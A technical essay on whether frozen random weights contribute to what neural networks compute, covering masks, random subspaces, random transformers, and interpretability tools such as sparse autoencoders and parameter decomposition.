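There appears to be no study from 2025 or 2026 that resets single layers of a language model to their random initial values, or re-randomizes them, and then tests the model without retraining. The nearest experiments each change something else:

- *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) put layers of fine-tuned models back to their values from before fine-tuning. Those values were already the product of pretraining.
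- *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) re-randomized whole models, in one version keeping the trained embeddings.
- *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) redrew the weights of every transformer block at once and kept the trained embeddings and final normalization, to obtain an untrained model for comparison.

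Older work came closer to testing whether the particular draw matters. *Rethinking the Value of Transformer Components* (2020) scored each component of a transformer by how far its weights could move back toward their initial values before performance dropped by more than a set amount. *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models* (2020) re-randomized single layers of BERT and then fine-tuned the whole model on three language tasks. This made little difference, except when the first layer was re-randomized and the task was judging grammatical acceptability. But fine-tuning let the other layers adapt to the new values, so the experiment can't show whether they had depended on the old ones.

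Transformers have skip connections, so some of their layers might tolerate a fresh draw of random weights as residual blocks do, but others probably would not. *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (2026) disabled one layer at a time in a 135-million-parameter model and classed 10 of its 30 layers as redundant, but disabling layer 11 raised perplexity more than 600-fold.

In language models too, resetting weights to their initial values would probably do less harm than drawing new random ones, since most weights kept their initial signs in the small transformer that Sakai and Ichikawa trained.

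## Whether the function lies in the random weights or in what is trained around them

A network can fail without its particular random weights even if those weights explain little of what it does. A skeptic can object that the network's function comes entirely from its trained parts. The random weights are generated before the network sees any data, so they can't contain information about the task. Whatever distinguishes a digit classifier from a clothing classifier must be in the mask, the scales, the embeddings or the readout. On this view, calling the network "untrained" only means that something other than the random weights was trained.

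The objection is right about where the information is. But weights can contribute to a network without containing information about its task.

### Dependence, information and computation

The claim that certain weights carry a network's function can mean three things. The output may depend on them, so that deleting or replacing them makes the network perform worse. They may hold information about the task that someone could learn by examining them. Or they may perform steps of the computation, turning the input into intermediate results that lead to the output.

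Random weights can have one of these properties without the other, even in the earlier three-unit network. With readout weights of −2.5, 5 and 0, the network gives 1 for the input (2, 1) and −1 for (2, 0.5). Reversing the signs of the readout weights swaps the two answers without changing the six random weights. The random weights therefore hold no information about which task the network performs, but they compute the activations that let the readout distinguish the two inputs.

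Unit C also computes an activation (2.6 for the first input), but its readout weight is zero, so it doesn't affect the output. If earlier training had shaped unit C's weights, they would still hold information that the output no longer depends on.

We also learn little from the readout weights alone, because their effect depends on what units A and B respond to. A complete description of the network needs both the random weights and the readout weights, although the seed of the random number generator is enough to specify the random weights.

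### How much information a mask can hold

If a mask keeps a fraction k of N weights, the number of possible masks is "N choose kN". The base-2 logarithm of that number is the most information the mask can hold, in bits. For large N, it is approximately N·H(k), where

H(k) = −k log₂ k − (1 − k) log₂(1 − k).

With k = 0.3, this gives 0.52 + 0.36 = 0.88 bits per weight in the original network. The best ImageNet mask in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* kept 30% of 69 million weights, so it could hold up to 61 million bits, or about 3 bits per remaining weight.

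Trained weights seem to hold a similar amount. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) measured 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter in language models, and an earlier estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li was about 2. The table applies this range to trained image classifiers and compares them with the mask. The absolute limit is based on storing each trained weight in 32 bits.

| Trained part | Adjustable values | Absolute limit | At 2 to 3.6 bits each |
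|---|---|---|---|
| Mask on a random Wide ResNet-50 | 69 million | 61 million bits | – |
| All weights of ResNet-34 | 21.8 million | 698 million bits | 44 to 78 million bits |
| Scales and shifts of ResNet-866 | 64,700 | 2.1 million bits | 130,000 to 230,000 bits |
| Scales and shifts of ResNet-110 | 8,300 | 270,000 bits | 17,000 to 30,000 bits |

The masked network matched the trained ResNet-34's accuracy on ImageNet, and the mask can store about as much information as the trained weights probably do. The skeptic's objection is therefore strong for masks. Masking only sets some weights to zero, but the masked network may have learned as much from the data as the trained one did.

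The comparison is rough, because the rates come from language models that memorized data. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* that earlier studies underestimated capacity by training too briefly and tuning too little. Their one-layer transformers memorized up to 49,920 random facts, and the required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. But the trained embedding table also grew with the number of facts, and it could hold much of the information.

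A mask may also hold far less information than its maximum, because choosing one of many equally good masks conveys little about the task. In *Sparse Random Networks for Communication-Efficient Federated Learning*, Isik, Pase and colleagues (2022) had many devices train a shared mask on their own data and repeatedly send updates to a server. According to *Data Compression with Stochastic Codes* (2026), better coding can make these updates up to 82 times smaller than the masks, since each device's mask probabilities get closer to the shared ones as training goes on.

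At 3.6 bits each, ResNet-110's scales and shifts can store only 30,000 bits, far fewer than the roughly 166,000 needed to record the labels of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Yet with only these parameters trained, the network classified 69.5% of new images correctly. Training the same number of individual weights instead gave much lower accuracy, so it matters which parameters are trained as well as how many.

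### Frozen layers compared with removed layers

Comparing a network with and without its random weights can show whether they compute anything useful, which counting bits can't. Zhang and colleagues made this comparison with ResNets in which they trained only the first block of each stage and the layers outside the stages. They froze the other blocks at their random initial values in one version and removed them before training in another. Because they trained the same parameters in both versions, any systematic difference in the results comes from the random blocks. The table gives each version's error on new images.

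| Network | All blocks trained | Other blocks frozen | Other blocks removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 8.40% | 11.74% | 9.23% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-101 | 8.53% | 9.21% | 9.23% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-152 | 8.54% | 9.17% | 9.23% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 34.74% | 44.36% | 41.50% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 32.78% | 36.03% | 41.50% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 31.74% | 35.75% | 41.50% |

The figures in the last column don't vary with depth because removing the blocks leaves the same small network each time.

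In ResNet-50, the trained blocks scored nearly 3 points higher on ImageNet when they were trained without the random blocks. A network like this may well fail if someone deletes its random blocks after training, because the trained blocks have adapted to them. The network would then depend on its random blocks even though they contribute nothing useful.

In ResNet-152, the random blocks lowered the ImageNet error by 5.75 points, which is 59% of the improvement from including and training those blocks. The random blocks held no information about the photographs, so they must have helped by computing something that the trained blocks could use. On CIFAR-10, the random blocks in the two deeper networks made almost no difference.

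Zhang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet accuracy requires the random projections in the frozen layers, but their ResNet-50 result, in which 12 random blocks lowered accuracy, contradicts this. It is unclear why 12 random blocks lowered accuracy when 29 or 46 raised it. The paper doesn't report how much these accuracies varied between runs. The networks also lacked batch normalization, which reduced the error of a fully trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 34.8% to 28.2%. Repeating the comparison with normalization would show whether the harm came from random blocks in general or from poorly scaled signals.

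Trained layers can be unnecessary too. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed up to half the layers of some language models and, after a little further training, found minimal loss on question-answering tests. So the fact that a network works without certain layers is no reason to think those layers were random or never learned anything.

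The random transformers of Zhong and Andreas are a clearer case of useful computation. Without the frozen layers, each position's output would depend only on its own token and position, because nothing else moves information between positions. No choice of embeddings could make the model add two numbers or look up an earlier value. The frozen layers must perform those steps, although everything specific to the task is in the trained embeddings and unembedding.

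### Training in a random subspace

Some tasks need very few trained numbers because they have so many solutions. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, set all D weights of a network to

θ = θ₀ + Pz,

where θ₀ holds the random initial weights, P is a fixed random matrix with D rows and d columns, and z is a list of d trained numbers that start at zero. Every weight can change, but only in the combinations that P allows.

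"Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes" explains intrinsic dimension with a toy problem, which is to find 1,000 numbers such that the first hundred add up to 1, the next hundred to 2, and so on up to 10. These are ten conditions, so the solutions form a 990-dimensional space. If the 1,000 numbers are computed from d = 10 adjustable numbers through a fixed random matrix P, the conditions become ten equations in ten unknowns, which have a solution for almost any random P. The problem's intrinsic dimension is therefore ten, the number of conditions to satisfy.

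For neural networks, they increased d until the network reached 90% of the performance of an ordinarily trained one.

| Task and network | Weights | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 199,210 | 750 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 44,426 | 290 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 656,810 | 9,000 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 62,006 | 2,900 |
| ImageNet, convolutional | 1.2 million | more than 500,000 |
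| MNIST with random labels, fully connected | 959,610 | 190,000 |

The MNIST classifier in the first row can be rebuilt from two random seeds and 750 numbers, or about 24,000 bits. Memorizing random labels for the same digits took about 250 times as many numbers, because there was no rule to learn. Across 20 fully connected networks trained on MNIST, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24 but the intrinsic dimension varied only by a factor of 1.33, so the extra weights mostly added more ways to solve the same problem.

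Almost any random subspace of sufficient size may contain a solution, so a small number of trained parameters is weak evidence that a particular random draw is special. The random directions still help, because when Li and colleagues trained 1,000 small fully connected networks in the ordinary way, these generally needed more trained parameters to reach the same accuracy as networks trained in random subspaces. The difference was smaller for convolutional networks.

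Training needs fewer dimensions when the directions are learned than when they are random. *Low Dimensional Landscape Hypothesis is True* (2021) chose the subspace by analyzing how a network's weights moved during ordinary training, which reduced the required dimension by a further factor of about ten. But those directions already contain information about the task, so counting only the parameters trained within the subspace understates what the network learned.

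The measured dimension also depends on the training method. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) points out that gradient descent can fail to find solutions that exist in a subspace, and that the measured dimension changes with how much extra loss one tolerates.

### Random guesses around pretrained weights

If solutions are common enough, random guessing can find them without training. *Computing the Information Content of Trained Neural Networks* (Bernstein and Yue, 2021) uses this to define how much information a solution contains. If one random network in a million fits the training data, such a network can be described by a seed and the number of draws it took to find it. Writing down that number takes about log₂(1,000,000), or 20 bits. The choice of which draw to keep contains information about the task, even though no weights were adjusted.

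For a useful language model, the chance of success from scratch is negligible. The situation is very different around the weights of a large model that has already been trained. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, define solution density as

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m],

the probability that adding small Gaussian noise ε to the weights θ raises the score s on a task by at least m. In the Qwen2.5 family, this density rose steadily with model size, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Their method tries up to 5,000 random changes to the weights, keeps the 50 that score best on a small set of examples, and lets those 50 models vote on each answer. It mostly matched or beat standard methods of further training. Starting from weights that had never been trained, it scored near zero at every model size.

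Choosing 50 guesses out of 5,000 conveys at most about 400 bits. The same 400 bits achieve almost nothing with an untrained model, so nearly all the information the improved model uses to answer must already be in the pretrained weights. Gan and Isola also cite a 2026 result in which a model learned mathematical reasoning tasks through changes to only 13 parameters, which hold at most 416 bits at 32 bits each. Frozen weights can hold most of the information a model needs for a task if they were pretrained, but random ones hold none of it, however few parameters are trained around them.

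The guesses may not uncover new skills. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the method scored 86.7% with a 3-billion-parameter model. Of that score, 19.0 points came from questions that the original model had answered correctly but in the wrong format, and 12.3 points came from questions it had answered incorrectly.

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains from random weight changes without changing any weights. They gave each token a fixed random bonus or penalty, then selected and voted as before. On MATH-500, another mathematics test, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 63.3% to 81.3%, while the same number of random weight changes raised it to 74.7%. Much of the benefit apparently comes from varied answers, selection and voting, although useful solutions could still be common near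 pretrained weights. Both methods rely on what the model learned in pretraining.

### A program and its processor

One reply to the skeptic compares the trained part to a program and the random weights to a processor. A processor contains nothing specific to chess or payroll, but it executes every step of a chess program or a payroll program.

In *Supermasks in Superposition*, Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) kept one random network fixed and trained a separate mask for each task, so changing the mask changed which task the network performed. The network handled 2,500 versions of MNIST, each with the pixels scrambled in a different order. On 100 small tasks made from ImageNet, it averaged 89.6% accuracy and took up 195 megabytes. Training a separate network for each task gave 92.6% accuracy but took up 10.2 gigabytes.

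The analogy also holds when the random weights are redrawn. A mask made for the old weights fails on the new ones, much as machine code fails on a processor with a different instruction set, even if the new processor is just as good.

Training a mask over random weights is more like building a circuit from parts than writing a program for a processor. The mask determines which connections exist, while a program calls in order on operations that engineers designed. The parts can be very simple, since Zhou and colleagues' masks worked at least as well when every random weight in a layer had the same magnitude and only the signs were random. Trained embeddings are more like a program, because they enter the network as data, and the frozen attention layers compare and combine them.

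A good processor also keeps programs short, because a single instruction can carry out many operations. Random weights often don't keep the "program" short. When Burkholz copied a trained layer, it contained about as many scales as the layer had weights. On TinyStories, the random transformer of Zhong and Andreas needed about 14 times as many trained parameters as a fully trained model with similar performance. In such cases the random weights perform part of the computation, but a small trained network could do the same job with no more trained parameters.

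The frozen blocks in ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 did better by this standard, lowering the error on ImageNet by more than 5 points without adding any trained parameters.

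## What can be read from weights that include random ones

Anyone who explains a network from its weights can mistakenly discard random weights that the network needs, as a spectral test would if it classed the inner layers of a random transformer as noise. They can also find something meaningful in a random layer and wrongly conclude that the network learned it and uses it. Zhong and Andreas warned against inspecting parameters alone, but examining activations as well doesn't prevent this second mistake, because many things can be read from a random layer's activations that no later layer uses.

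### Random layers that compute every AND

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) considers inputs made of features that are each on (1) or off (0), with only a few on at once. The AND of two features x and y is 1 if both are on and 0 otherwise. The task, called universal AND, is to build one layer from which a linear readout can recover the AND of any pair. The obvious design gives each pair its own unit, ReLU(x + y − 1), which requires 499,500 units for 1,000 features.

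Hänni and colleagues need far fewer units. They connect each unit to a random subset of the features, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so that it turns on when at least two of its features are on. To read the AND of two features, they average the units connected to both. Other features can turn these units on by mistake, but this is rare when few features are on. To keep errors to at most ε, the number of units has to grow only as 1/ε², apart from logarithmic factors that include the number of features.

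They also proved that the same width is enough for a random layer with Gaussian weights and no biases. The readout adds the units whose weights for the two features have the same sign and subtracts those whose weights have opposite signs. Four units with weights of 1 or −1 show why this works.

| Weights for x and y | Both off | Only x on | Only y on | Both on | Readout weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
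| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1, −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| −1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| −1, −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Readout | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | |

With Gaussian weights, the unwanted terms cancel only on average. If all other features are off, a readout for a pair of features from 10,000 units has a typical error of about 0.03 when one of the two is on and 0.04 when both are. Making these errors ten times smaller takes a million units. Reading out more pairs takes hardly any extra units, because each pair has its own readout from the same layer.

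The number of active features also affects the scale of the readout. Suppose eight units cover every combination of signs for three features, and the readout weights are 0.25 and −0.25. The readout for x and y is 1 when only those two features are on, but 0.5 when the third is also on. The detailed proof therefore assumes that all inputs have about the same length, and adds two layers to even out the lengths if they don't.

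A random layer with 1,000 input features can contain 499,500 readable ANDs without any training. Hänni and colleagues warn that a linear probe, a readout trained to detect a concept in a network's activations, can therefore succeed even if the rest of the network ignores the concept. They suggest that this may explain why Marks found in 2024 that probes on language models can detect whether exactly one of two arbitrary concepts is present.

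Their theorem for random weights covers only one layer of computation. To chain many layers, they add specially constructed layers that correct errors before they build up.

### What small networks learn on this task

In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained small networks on universal AND, typically with 100 features, three of them on at a time, and 1,000 hidden units. Each unit learned a substantial weight for every feature, unlike in the sparse design. These weights took only two values, typically 0.1 for about three-quarters of the features and −0.25 for the rest, with no visible pattern in which features got which value. For any pair of features, the units fell into the same four groups as in the table, and the trained readout added and subtracted the groups in the same way.

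Newgas argues that the dense solution is more accurate because each readout averages over all the units. By a rough calculation, this advantage holds when the number of active features is much smaller than the square root of the number of units. The experiment is too small to test that comparison well, because with 100 features and 1,000 units, the sparse recipe (using natural logarithms) would connect each unit to 67% of the features.

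Newgas also froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout, which developed a similar pattern. The learned two-valued weights reduced the loss only by a constant factor. When ten or more features were on at once, training left the first layer of some networks at its initial values and changed only the readout. Other networks just added the two features instead of computing their AND.

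In these networks the first layer looks random whether or not training changed it, and the readout determines which ANDs the network outputs. The task may favor this arrangement because it requires every pair equally. If it required only a few particular ANDs, the network would be more likely to have dedicated units for them.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

A sparse autoencoder is a network that researchers train on another network's activations, in the hope of splitting them into parts that people can understand. It converts a list of activations x into a much longer list of latents z, almost all of them zero, and rebuilds x as

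x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …,

where b is a constant and each dᵢ is a learned direction. Ideally, each latent corresponds to one concept.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* tested whether the usual ways of scoring latents can tell a trained model from a random one. The researchers used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Their autoencoders had 64 times as many latents as activations, with 32 latents active at a time. They compared several versions of each model:

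- the trained model;
- the same model at its original random initialization;
- two models with new Gaussian weights that matched the mean and variance of each trained matrix, one of which kept the trained embeddings;
- a control in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token, so that a word never had the same embedding twice.

They sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder. For each one, a language model processed the texts that most activated the latent and wrote an explanation of it. The model then used the explanation to classify whether marks on tokens in a text showed where the latent was active. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

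In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The autoencoders also often rebuilt the activations of trained and random versions similarly well. But random versions of the smallest models scored lower than the trained ones, which agrees with the clear difference Bricken and colleagues had found in one-layer transformers.

Random models can score well because a latent that responds to a single word is easy to explain. The random versions of the 6.9-billion-parameter model had latents for "trainers", "papers" and "tasks", for example. These words are already distinct in the embeddings, and random layers preserve the distinction. If the activations are a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which has the same latents z but new directions WD. Random layers may also create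 some of this structure, since small random networks with ReLU units made Gaussian noise easier to describe with few latents.

The trained and random models differed in how many different tokens activated each latent. In the trained model, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, but in the random versions most still responded to one or a few. Only the trained model had latents that responded to many tokens and still matched their explanations well. The researchers recommend comparing results with a random model, since a high average score alone is not evidence of learned computation. They don't conclude that autoencoders find nothing real in trained models.

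These random models could not do anything useful. The random transformers that Zhong and Andreas suggested for testing such tools would be a harder test, because they solve tasks through mechanisms that are partly known. An autoencoder that found only single-token latents in such a transformer would have failed to capture how the transformer works.

### How parameter decomposition works

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into parts. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) requires that the parts add up to the network's parameters, that as few of them as possible be needed for any one input, and that each be as simple as possible, with low rank and few layers involved. Together, these requirements favor the shortest description of what the network does on each input.

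Their method used gradients to estimate which parts mattered for an input, and the user had to choose in advance how many to keep. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced this estimate with a more direct test. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one parts, W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ. For every input, small trained networks rate how necessary each part is, from 0 to 1. The method multiplies each part by a random number between its rating and 1, so a part rated 1 stays intact and a part rated 0 may shrink by any amount. Training penalizes both high ratings and changes in the network's output, so a part should get a high rating only if the network needs it.

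The 2026 method that Bushnaq and colleagues applied to a language model also searches for the multipliers that do the most damage, so it counts parts that cancel each other as needed. If one part raises an output by 3 and another lowers it by 3, removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one shifts it by 3.

### Decomposing a random matrix that the network needs

The closest cases in these papers are matrices that a network uses in every direction. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey inserted an identity matrix, which passes its input through unchanged, into a small network. Their method found as many rank-one parts as the matrix had dimensions. In another network, the method split the output matrix of a 50-unit layer into 50 parts that looked noisy individually but were active together, and the researchers treated them as a single 50-dimensional part. They did not decompose that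 network's fixed random embedding matrix.

The requirements suggest that how a random matrix would be divided into parts depends on the inputs it receives. The matrix in the attention example has rows (0.5, −1.2) and (1.1, 0.4). If every input is a multiple of (1, 0), the network needs only the first column, so one part is enough and the rest can be discarded. If some inputs are (1, 0) and others are (0, 1), the natural parts are the two columns, each needed for only one kind of input. If the inputs point in all directions, nearly every input requires both parts, and there are many equally good ways to choose them.

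Finding that a matrix decomposes into parts with clear roles is therefore not evidence that training shaped its weights. When every input is either (1, 0) or (0, 1), each part has a clear role even though its weights are random. The clear roles come from the inputs, much as the easily explained latents in random transformers come from the embeddings. If inputs pointed in all directions, the decomposition would be accurate but would explain little, because it would leave the random matrix as one block that every input uses.

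The random transformers of Zhong and Andreas are probably somewhere between these cases. In modular addition, a few directions held most of the variation in the embeddings and in the activations after the first layer. Braun and colleagues note that the parts in their decomposition will ignore directions that have no activations or don't affect the output. A decomposition would then keep a small slice of each random matrix and discard much of the rest. A reader could see from the slice which random values the network uses, but explaining why those values are useful would also require the trained embeddings.

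The 2026 method treats the remainder, the portion of the weights that its parts fail to capture, as never needed. Training penalizes the size of the remainder and also tests the network with some or all of it removed. If the network needed random weights in the remainder, removing them would raise the loss and push training to move them into the parts. However, this works only for weights that matter on the training texts.

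In the language model, only about 10,000 of the 38,912 parts were ever appreciably needed. The second layer had 848 such parts across six matrices with 768 dimensions each, or 4,608 dimensions in total. Those parts could cover at most 18% of the dimensions, while a full random background left over from initialization would extend over all of them. Most of such a background would therefore have to be in the remainder or in parts classed as unneeded. This inference rests only on the counts, and comparing the parts with the model's initial weights would test it directly.

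The supposedly unneeded parts still have some effect. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the parts rated above zero at each position in a text, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. A short search for the most damaging multipliers did fairly little damage, but a search of 160 steps or more changed the network's predictions drastically. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the network should not be completely resistant to such searches, so it is unclear how much of this damage counts against the decomposition.

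### Helpful connections and interference

Another approach is to measure what each weight does, however random it looks. In Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers at Anthropic rewrote a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters as about 331 million direct connections between its tokens, positions, internal features and outputs. They call a connection effective if it strongly influences the model's predictions, and helpful if removing it raises the loss. Interference consists of connections that have no useful effect or do harm.

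The token "IN" has a connection to each of the 4,096 tokens that could come next. The connection strengths were roughly normally distributed, as random numbers often are, but some connections were clearly useful. The strongest one, to "utions", was harmful and about a thousand times less effective than the most effective ones. The most effective connection was to "T", followed by "E", and both letters plausibly follow "IN" in words written in capitals. For example, "E" completes "ACETYLCHOLINE".

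Across the whole model, the most effective connections were overwhelmingly helpful, while moderately effective ones were a mix of helpful and harmful. Removing the least effective 85% raised the loss by less than 0.1. But in a random sample, nearly half of the connections helped at least slightly on average. An estimated 2.4% of the connections provide 90% of the total help, and 13.6% provide 99%. Even 2% of the connections is more than twice the number of parameters in the original model, so removing interference does not by itself leave a description short enough to read.

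The researchers expect similar interference in parameter decompositions. Their measures don't depend on where a weight came from, so a frozen random weight would count as helpful if it lowered the loss.

These measures also depend on the texts used to calculate them. A connection that looks useless on ordinary text could matter on unusual text, much as leftover initial values mattered on strange images in Belrose and Scherlis's digit classifier. Measuring helpfulness also takes a lot of computation. The researchers used a billion tokens even for a sample of 1,111 connections.

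### Predicting a random network's average output

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, developed a way to calculate a wide random network's average output from its weights without explaining each weight individually or running the network on any input. Its paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) describes the method for ReLU networks with Gaussian inputs.

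For a single hidden layer, the calculation is exact. If the inputs are independent standard Gaussians, the sum entering a unit with weights w is Gaussian with standard deviation ‖w‖, and its average after ReLU is ‖w‖/√(2π). In the earlier three-unit network, the weights of units A, B and C have lengths 1.30, 0.85 and 1.17, which gives average activations of 0.52, 0.34 and 0.47. With the original output weights, the network's average output is

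0.7 × 0.52 − 0.4 × 0.34 + 0.3 × 0.47 = 0.37.

Later layers are harder because the activations they receive are no longer Gaussian. ARC's algorithm starts from Gaussian approximations and tracks the most important departures from them. It uses the network's actual weights, so the estimate is for that particular draw of the weights.

The usual alternative, sampling, runs the network on many random inputs and averages the results. If the depth is fixed and the permitted error is small enough, ARC's method needs about n times fewer operations than sampling for a network of width n. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it was more accurate than sampling over a wide range of amounts of computation, and sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the operations. However, it often took longer to run because the researchers had not optimized the software.

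The method can also estimate the probability of rare outputs. Using about as much computation as running N samples, it sometimes came within 30% of the correct probability for events a hundred times rarer than one in N. Sampling would almost always miss such events. ARC hopes eventually to use such estimates to detect dangerous behavior that never appears in testing.

The current method relies on the weights being random. Training can make more complicated departures from a Gaussian distribution important, and the algorithm would need a way to identify which ones to track. One idea is to describe trained weights as a random draw from a more structured distribution, although ARC doubts the simplest version would work.

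Frozen random layers in a trained network would also be difficult to analyze, even though their weights are still an ordinary random draw. The trained embeddings are adapted to that draw, so the random layers don't receive typical Gaussian inputs. The average output over Gaussian inputs would therefore not show whether one of Zhong and Andreas's transformers can add numbers.
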